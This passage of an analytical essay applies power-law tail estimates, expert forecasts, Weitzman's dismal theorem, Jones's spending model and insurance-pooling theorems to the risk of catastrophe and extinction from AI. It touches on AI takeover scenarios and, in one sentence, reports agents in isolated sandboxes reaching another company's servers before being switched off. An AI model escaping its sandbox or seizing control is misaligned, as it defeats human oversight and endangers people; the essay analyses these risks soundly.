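| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.75 |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 0.60 |

The figures for 2100 are close to the α of 0.63 for wars and 0.62 for epidemics. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds an α of about 1 for past catastrophes of all kinds that killed at least 1 percent of people. The forecasts should not be treated as another measurement of the same tail, though. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and an extinction risk about a tenth of AI's. That implies an α near 2, even though nuclear weapons would cause mass death mainly through war. The superforecasters evidently did not extend the power law for wars up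 to extinction, so there is no reason to think they did so for AI.

Implied exponents are also sensitive to error, because a tenfold error in either probability changes α by a full unit. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 10 percent and believes that extinction has a probability of 0.1 percent, but never reports a probability below 1 percent. The reported probabilities then imply an α of 1 instead of 2. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no track record would reveal this habit. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows every true probability, and another reports the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the first would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance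 of scoring higher.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament gave AI extinction a probability of zero, which makes the implied α infinite for any of them who thought a catastrophe possible. The forecasts are also old, and they depend on when forecasters expect advanced AI. Among the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent. When the survey asked them about extinction from any cause if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the median was 1 percent.

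One way to check whether these forecasts describe a power law is to extend them to smaller death tolls. Both pairs for 2100 imply about 120 AI disasters with at least 8,000 deaths before the end of the century, or one and a half a year. None has happened so far. This doesn't refute the forecasts, because the risk may be concentrated in later decades, but it suggests that their exponents apply only to the largest events, if at all.

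### Grilo's calculation and the all-or-nothing objection

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk, has also used a power law to argue that high forecasts of extinction are incoherent. In an online exchange, another writer put the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at about 20 percent and the chance that AI causes extinction at 30 percent. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6 percent risk of extinction within ten years. He then applied a tail exponent of 1.60, the mean from fits to battle deaths. With that exponent, a death toll ten times larger is about 40 times rarer (10^1.60), so a 6 percent risk of extinction would imply a 239 percent chance of losing at least 10 percent of the population, which is impossible.

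The figure of 1.60 is almost certainly a density exponent. It lies well inside the published range of density exponents for battle deaths, while every war fit covered above has a tail exponent below 1. With a tail exponent of α = 0.60, a toll ten times larger is only 4 times rarer, and the chance of losing at least 10 percent is about 24 percent. That is high for a ten-year period but not impossible, so the charge of incoherence does not hold.

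A weaker version of the argument still holds. Under the corrected power law, a 6 percent risk of extinction implies an 18 percent risk of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. The other writer put the probability of such a disaster at around one in a thousand, because a superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one. Combined with the 6 percent risk of extinction, that implies an α of 0.007. Taken literally as a power law, this would mean a 7 percent chance over the decade of an AI event that kills at least eight people, with six out of seven such events killing everyone, which nobody believes. An exponent this close to zero is a sign that the forecaster is thinking of a lump of probability at H.

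Grilo's reply was that real tails do the opposite and thin out near the limit. Under a power law, a catastrophe that has killed 8 billion people is as likely to reach 16 billion deaths as one that has killed 4 billion is to reach 8 billion, although the first is impossible. This is a fair point for wars and epidemics, since survivors become harder to reach. Several teams in the 2022 tournament made the same argument about AI, saying that isolated populations would take a lot of effort to find and would pose no threat to an AI. The disagreement is about whether an AI that had defeated organized resistance would have any reason to go after the remaining survivors, or would unintentionally destroy what they need to live, and war deaths provide no evidence about either.

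Some outcomes also fall between no harm and extinction. Armed forces might stop a takeover after heavy losses, and a successful takeover might leave most people alive. Freitas-Groff used a range of historical comparisons to estimate that a superhuman AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of current human resources, and that the risk of extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. If control without extinction is more likely, some of the probability concentrated at H shifts to lower death tolls, although the harm may still be enormous by other measures.

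The reasonable model is a mixture of a tail of ordinary AI accidents and attacks and a separate probability of losing control. Fitting the tail doesn't estimate that probability. Grilo, for instance, fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes and got a 0.004 percent chance of extinction from an AI malfunction by 2100. Suppose we are 99 percent confident in that model and give 1 percent to one in which the risk is 30 percent. The combined risk is then 0.3 percent, about 75 times Grilo's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the model we gave 1 percent.

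### Whether the past is a guide to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of past events to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Such an estimate needs a reference class, a set of similar events, and they hold that extinction from AI resembles nothing that has happened. They contrast it with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics connects the energy of an impact to its frequency and damage, so extrapolating to large ones is justified. AI has neither a long series of small events nor a theory that connects them to large ones. They accept that the difference is one of degree, since no reference class is uniquely correct.

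Freitas-Groff responds by using many imperfect reference classes and looking at the range of estimates. Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can pick the comparison that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. For example, the average 50-year extinction risk is about 0.005 percent if AI resembles asteroids, supernovas and bioterrorism, but 6.7 percent if it resembles the arrival of a more capable species, a difference of more than a thousandfold. This range shows that the risk is not obviously negligible, but it doesn't help estimate the exponent α, because these classes concern how often the worst case happens, not how smaller harms are distributed. For estimating α, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds for extinction, but it is much weaker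 for AI-enabled cyberattacks or software failures, because the insurance data include similar events.

Even there, the systems are changing quickly. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so loss records always lag behind the current systems. If the harm an incident could do grew at the same pace, it would grow 512-fold in three years. Pooling those years would make the data look heavy-tailed even if the tail in any one month were thin. Past data could also make the tail look too thin, if newer systems can fail in ways that older ones could not.

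Two thousand years of new weapons could have left the exponent α for war deaths almost unchanged. In an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, published as *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb said that the α of wars stays the same as one goes back in time and only the scale changes. His estimates with Cirillo are consistent with this, since dropping the wars before 1500 moves α only from 0.67 to 0.71. But it took centuries of data to find that out, and an estimate for AI would have to assume a stable exponent in advance.

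Incident records may also lack the most harmful kind of event. Henderson and colleagues assume that small and large cyber events come from one distribution, but their claims data cover five years of crime and accidents and include no all-out attack by a major power. Nagaraj and Lee explain that a faulty update strikes at random, whereas an attacker chooses the target and the moment. They add that a model shared by thousands of firms is worth more to an attacker but doesn't necessarily cost more to attack. Leaving out deliberate attacks of this kind makes a fitted tail too thin, which is a reason to distrust low estimates of harm more than high ones.

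Taleb's general rule, as he told Walker, is to assume a fat tail unless knowledge of the process rules it out, as biology rules out a person five kilometres tall. A record without extreme events is not evidence against a fat tail, and we should suspect one in processes that multiply. By that rule, AI harm should count as fat-tailed until someone shows what limits it.

He did not apply the rule to AI. He argued that there was no present reason for precaution because a robot cannot climb stairs and people can switch a computer off. When Walker asked about AI that automates AI research and improves itself, he said constraints should come if that happens. These are claims that H is small, not claims about α. The attack on Hugging Face weakens them, because it needed no robots and agents in isolated sandboxes reached another company's servers before anyone switched them off.

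## Estimating expected harm from AI and deciding with it

### A worked estimate

Every input in this estimate is an assumption, and the aim is only to show which inputs matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance this century of an AI disaster that kills at least one million people, and that its death toll follows a Pareto distribution starting at one million, with any toll above 8 billion counted as 8 billion.

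| α | Expected deaths per disaster | After the 10% chance | Share from events that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90 million | 9 million | 41% |
| 0.8 | 26 million | 2.6 million | 23% |
| 1.2 | 5 million | 0.5 million | 3% |

We could not rule out any of the three exponents by analogy with other hazards, so the estimate varies by a factor of about 17 depending on α alone. It also depends on how we treat the cap. At α = 0.6, truncating the distribution at 8 billion gives 53 million deaths per disaster instead of 90 million.

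Someone who thinks α = 0.6 and α = 1.2 are equally likely should average the two expected death tolls, which gives 47 million per disaster. Averaging the exponents instead, to get α = 0.9, gives only 16 million. Uncertainty about the exponent raises the estimate because the heavier tail raises the expected toll far more than the thinner one lowers it.

A separate 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone adds 80 million expected deaths, about nine times as many as the α = 0.6 tail. The total is then 89 million with α = 0.6 and 80.5 million with α = 1.2, so the exponent hardly matters. The chance of extinction contributes more expected deaths than even the α = 0.6 tail if it is above about 0.11 percent. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 correspond to 30 million expected deaths for superforecasters and 240 million for AI experts.

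This changes which measures look worthwhile. Lowering the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8 million lives in expectation, nearly as many as preventing every disaster in the α = 0.6 tail.

### What bounds the harm

If only people now alive count, H is about 8 billion and the mean is finite. But as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasize that extinction would also prevent potentially trillions of future lives. At α = 0.6, raising H by a factor of 1,000, to 8 trillion, raises the mean about 16-fold, to 1.4 billion lives per disaster. At α = 1.2, the same increase in H raises the mean only from 5.2 million to 5.8 million.

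The 16-fold figure assumes that the power law continues smoothly from 8 billion to 8 trillion, which is an odd model of future lives because extinction eliminates all of them at once. If every event that reaches the old cap eliminates 8 trillion lives, the mean at α = 0.6 rises about 400-fold, to 36 billion, and the contribution of the 1 percent lump rises 1,000-fold. Whether to count future people is a moral question, and it affects the estimate more than any plausible change in α.

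Permanent harm could remove the bound. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Taleb and several colleagues, measures harm as destruction added up over the time it persists, which makes permanent harm infinite. The same reasoning applies to suffering under a regime that never ends.

The expected duration of a bad state can still be infinite even if the state is certain to end. If it has a constant chance p of ending each year, its expected duration is 1/p years, or 10,000 years when p is 1 in 10,000. But nobody knows p. If we treat p as uniform between 0 and 1, the expected duration is infinite, because 1/p then has an infinite mean. Uncertainty about a parameter can thus make an expectation infinite even when every particular value of the parameter gives a finite one.

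### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) built a general argument, now known as the dismal theorem, on this effect. He assumed that the scale of a possible shock, such as how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide, is uncertain and that people learn about it from limited data. He also assumed that relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however poor people become. Relative risk aversion is the percentage by which marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, rises when consumption falls by 1 percent.

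Suppose shocks follow a normal distribution whose scale we don't know. Our forecast then has to mix many normal distributions, some of them very wide. More data make the wide ones less likely but never rule them out, so the tail of the mixture falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman calls any such tail fat, even if the mean is finite, as it is for the lognormal. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility grows faster than the probability shrinks, so expected marginal utility is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost any amount of consumption today to have slightly more in the worst futures.

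A simpler case shows the connection with α. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c, and relative risk aversion is 2, so that marginal utility at c is 1/c². Marginal utility exceeds u when c is below 1/√u, so the chance of exceeding u is proportional to u^(−0.5), and α is 0.5. Mean marginal utility is therefore infinite, even though nobody can lose more than 100 percent of their consumption. A bound on physical harm doesn't guarantee a finite expected value if the value we put on that harm has no bound. Weitzman's result is stronger, because in his model the chance of near-zero consumption falls more slowly than any power of c, which makes the mean infinite for any positive risk aversion.

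The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2009 that the theorem holds only for restrictive combinations of tails and preferences, because it requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay nearly everything it had to remove an arbitrarily small chance of ruin, and no society does this for asteroids. The economist Robert Pindyck added in 2011 that if marginal utility has a limit, its expected value is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) cites the exchange with Nordhaus as an example of how fat tails disrupt ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

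The critics are right that the infinity comes from an implausible assumption about preferences. Weitzman avoided it too, by putting a finite value on the loss of civilization, much as governments put a value on a life. He warned that the answer then depends heavily on that value. In the simpler case above, if consumption can't fall below some floor, lowering that floor tenfold raises expected marginal utility about tenfold, and we can't work out where the floor is from data on ordinary losses.

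### Large spending without infinite harm

Jones concludes, without relying on fat tails, that removing a 1 percent risk of death from AI is worth more than a year of GDP per person. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing that risk is worth about $100,000 per person, while annual GDP per person is about $85,000.

In his model, society chooses how much to spend over a decade to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of it. Spending x leaves a risk of

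δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and a is the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If δ₀ is only 0.5 percent, the best choice is 8.3 percent of GDP.

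Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including δ₀ from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, optimal spending is above zero only if the risk exceeds about a quarter of a percent. The superforecasters' median of 0.03 percent by 2050 would therefore justify no spending, while a 3 percent risk within the decade would justify a great deal.

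Effectiveness is the weakest input because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given budget removes, so the 8.1 percent average mainly reflects the ranges Jones chose. The formula may also undervalue the first dollars spent if some precautions are cheap and effective. Still, his calculation, which treats extinction as a finite loss with a probability, shows that a strong case for spending does not require a fat tail, infinite harm or any concern for future generations. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline answer from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

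### Ranges, tail measures and scenarios

In a commentary on pandemic forecasting, Taleb (2020) objects to basing decisions on single-number forecasts. He argues that variables with α at or below 1 cannot be forecast, and that as a rule of thumb we should treat any variable with α up to 2.5 the same way. When α is about 1.13, he writes, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. He would rather use properties of the tail, as Dutch engineers do when they design dams for the highest sea levels rather than the average ones.

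This is a good argument against relying on sample averages or predicting the next death toll, but it doesn't rule out estimating expected harm, which is a weight for comparing options. Cirillo and Taleb computed one themselves when they estimated the shadow mean. The argument does support reporting a range and stating the bound. In the worked example, the range is 0.5 million to 89 million expected deaths, depending on α and on whether the 1 percent chance of extinction is included. Listing the tail and the chance of extinction separately is better still, since different evidence bears on each.

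Taleb also considers it uninformative to forecast whether an event will exceed some threshold, because the forecast leaves out how far the event might exceed it. This is true of most disasters but not of extinction, because the size of the loss is fixed once we have decided whose lives count, and only the probability is left to forecast.

Tail measures can replace the mean, but they don't remove the uncertainty behind it. Value at risk is the loss that has a small chance, say 1 percent, of being exceeded. Expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 1 percent. Taleb notes that finance and insurance rely on expected shortfall. But Chen and colleagues point out that it can be infinite when the mean is, so it also needs a cap.

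In the worked example without the lump, one disaster in a hundred kills more than 2.2 billion people if α is 0.6, and more than 46 million if α is 1.2. These thresholds are the 99 percent values at risk. The worst 1 percent of disasters kill 5.9 billion people on average in the first case and about 200 million in the second. The thresholds differ by a factor of 46 and the averages by a factor of 30, so both measures are even more sensitive to α than the mean is. A 99 percent value at risk also does not reflect how bad an outcome is if its probability is 0.9 percent.

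Scenarios can help estimate losses that have no historical precedent, and US terrorism insurers already have to use them this way. In one scenario, the federal terrorism insurance program asks each insurer to estimate its losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for frontier AI. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, a separate team of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process to gradually cover events that no one had imagined before.

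Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the two teams independent and for scenarios rich in causal detail, including what might have stopped the event. Such detail can also restrain pessimism, because it turns a vague fear into a sequence of steps that someone can judge. But people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. The total also covers only the events someone thought of, so it may leave out the worst ones. Scenarios are more useful for estimating the harm from particular failures and finding ways to prevent them than for estimating α.

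Companies face the same choice of measures on a smaller scale when they deploy an AI system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure causes harm and the expected severity. It keeps stressed and tail losses separate, which is sensible because a low average can hide a severe worst case. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

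### Precaution and forgone benefits

*The Precautionary Principle* rejects cost-benefit analysis for actions that might cause ruin, meaning harm that is both irreversible and systemic. It requires those who propose such an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. It leaves ordinary, recoverable harms to normal risk management.

There are two arguments for this. The first is that small risks of ruin accumulate with repetition. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk 10,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of ruin, and the chance approaches 100 percent as the repetitions continue. The second is that the harm from ruin is infinite, so any probability of it outweighs any finite benefit.

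The argument from repetition is stronger, but it fails if the risk from each new system falls quickly. If each new AI system carried half the risk of the previous one, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total risk could never exceed 2 in 10,000. The principle is most persuasive when developers keep building more powerful systems without getting better at controlling them.

The argument from infinite harm also counts against refusing to build AI, because refusing carries some risk of ruin too, for example from a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so we can only choose between them by comparing probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

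The benefits forgone by banning AI may also have a heavy tail. Chen and colleagues cite work by Silverberg and Verspagen that found α below 1 for the financial returns on some technological innovations. If AI's benefits are like this, the average benefit of past innovations understates what a ban would give up. Jones also reports that, in his earlier work, fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI lowered death rates from other causes.

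These points weaken the case for an absolute rule, but they don't make the two sides symmetrical. Society can't recover from extinction, but it can usually get a delayed benefit later, although people who die in the meantime cannot. A temporary delay that substantially lowers the risk of extinction is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent ban.

### Why pooling can fail

Insurance normally works because pooling many independent losses makes the average loss more predictable, but pooling can make it less predictable when the losses have an infinite mean. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that if independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with α at or below 1, a share in a pool of losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum.

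If two firms each face a loss of at least $1 million with α = 0.5, each has a 10 percent chance of losing more than $100 million on its own. If they agree to split all losses equally, each firm's chance rises to 14.1 percent. One loss must now reach about $200 million to cost each firm $100 million. A loss that large is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times less likely than a $100 million loss, but either firm could suffer it. For large losses, pooling equally among n firms multiplies each firm's risk by roughly n^(1−α), which is about 6 for 100 firms at α = 0.6. When the outcomes are gains, pooling helps because it raises the chance of a large gain, which is a reason to spread investment over many research projects.

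Real losses have a maximum, so their mean is finite, and the theorem never holds for losses with a finite mean unless all the losses are identical. Chen and colleagues later showed how much of the penalty for pooling remains when losses are capped. If 100 firms pool equally and no single loss can exceed $50 billion, pooling still raises each firm's chance of paying more than any given amount up to $500 million, the point at which the pool's combined losses equal one maximum loss. A pool that can't cover one maximum loss is therefore more likely to fail than a single insurer with the same capital per policy. With more capital, pooling can help, and a risk-averse firm that considers the whole distribution of capped losses prefers to pool.

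This explains why insurers currently keep AI coverage small. Trout and colleagues report that policy limits are in the tens of millions of dollars, low enough for one insurer to survive many separate claims. Low limits don't help much if thousands of claims arrive together, so some policies also exclude outages at the companies that supply the underlying models.

Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and a company that underwrites AI risk, expect private insurers to offer limited coverage for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above. They suggest several ways to cover the rest:

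- An industry mutual, in which the leading AI developers insure one another, share the cost of safety research and inspect one another's practices.
- Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, and they make up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market.
- Special liability rules, such as making other developers pay what a bankrupt one cannot.
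- A government backstop for losses above a set amount.

They also want insurers and governments to commission models of AI catastrophe scenarios, much as Carpenter and colleagues do.

Chen and colleagues' theorem about pooling shows that when every firm in a market holds an infinite-mean loss, firms gain nothing by sharing losses with one another, but all sides can gain if outsiders with more tolerance for risk take some of them. A mutual of AI developers would therefore be a poor way to spread unlimited losses. It makes more sense if a government covers everything above a limit that the mutual can afford. US nuclear insurance works this way, with private insurers covering roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covering about $13 billion more, and the government covering the rest. A mutual could also reduce the losses themselves, since members who pay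 for one another's accidents have a reason to prevent them.

Liability rules address a different problem, which is that a developer can't lose more than it owns and so ignores any harm beyond that point. If its assets equal a thousandth of the largest possible harm and α is 0.6, it bears only about a sixteenth of the expected harm. Making the rest of the industry pay the difference would give developers a reason to care about larger harms, but only up to the industry's combined wealth.

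A government backstop can also encourage risk-taking. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that federal terrorism insurance, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has done so, and they suggest that governments demand security measures or premiums in return for coverage. They argue for agreeing on the terms before a disaster, because insurers withdrew terrorism coverage after the September 11 attacks, and the loss of coverage grounded aircraft and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. They accept that no institution can insure against extinction. Insurance can reduce that risk only indirectly, by making developers prevent smaller disasters that share its causes.
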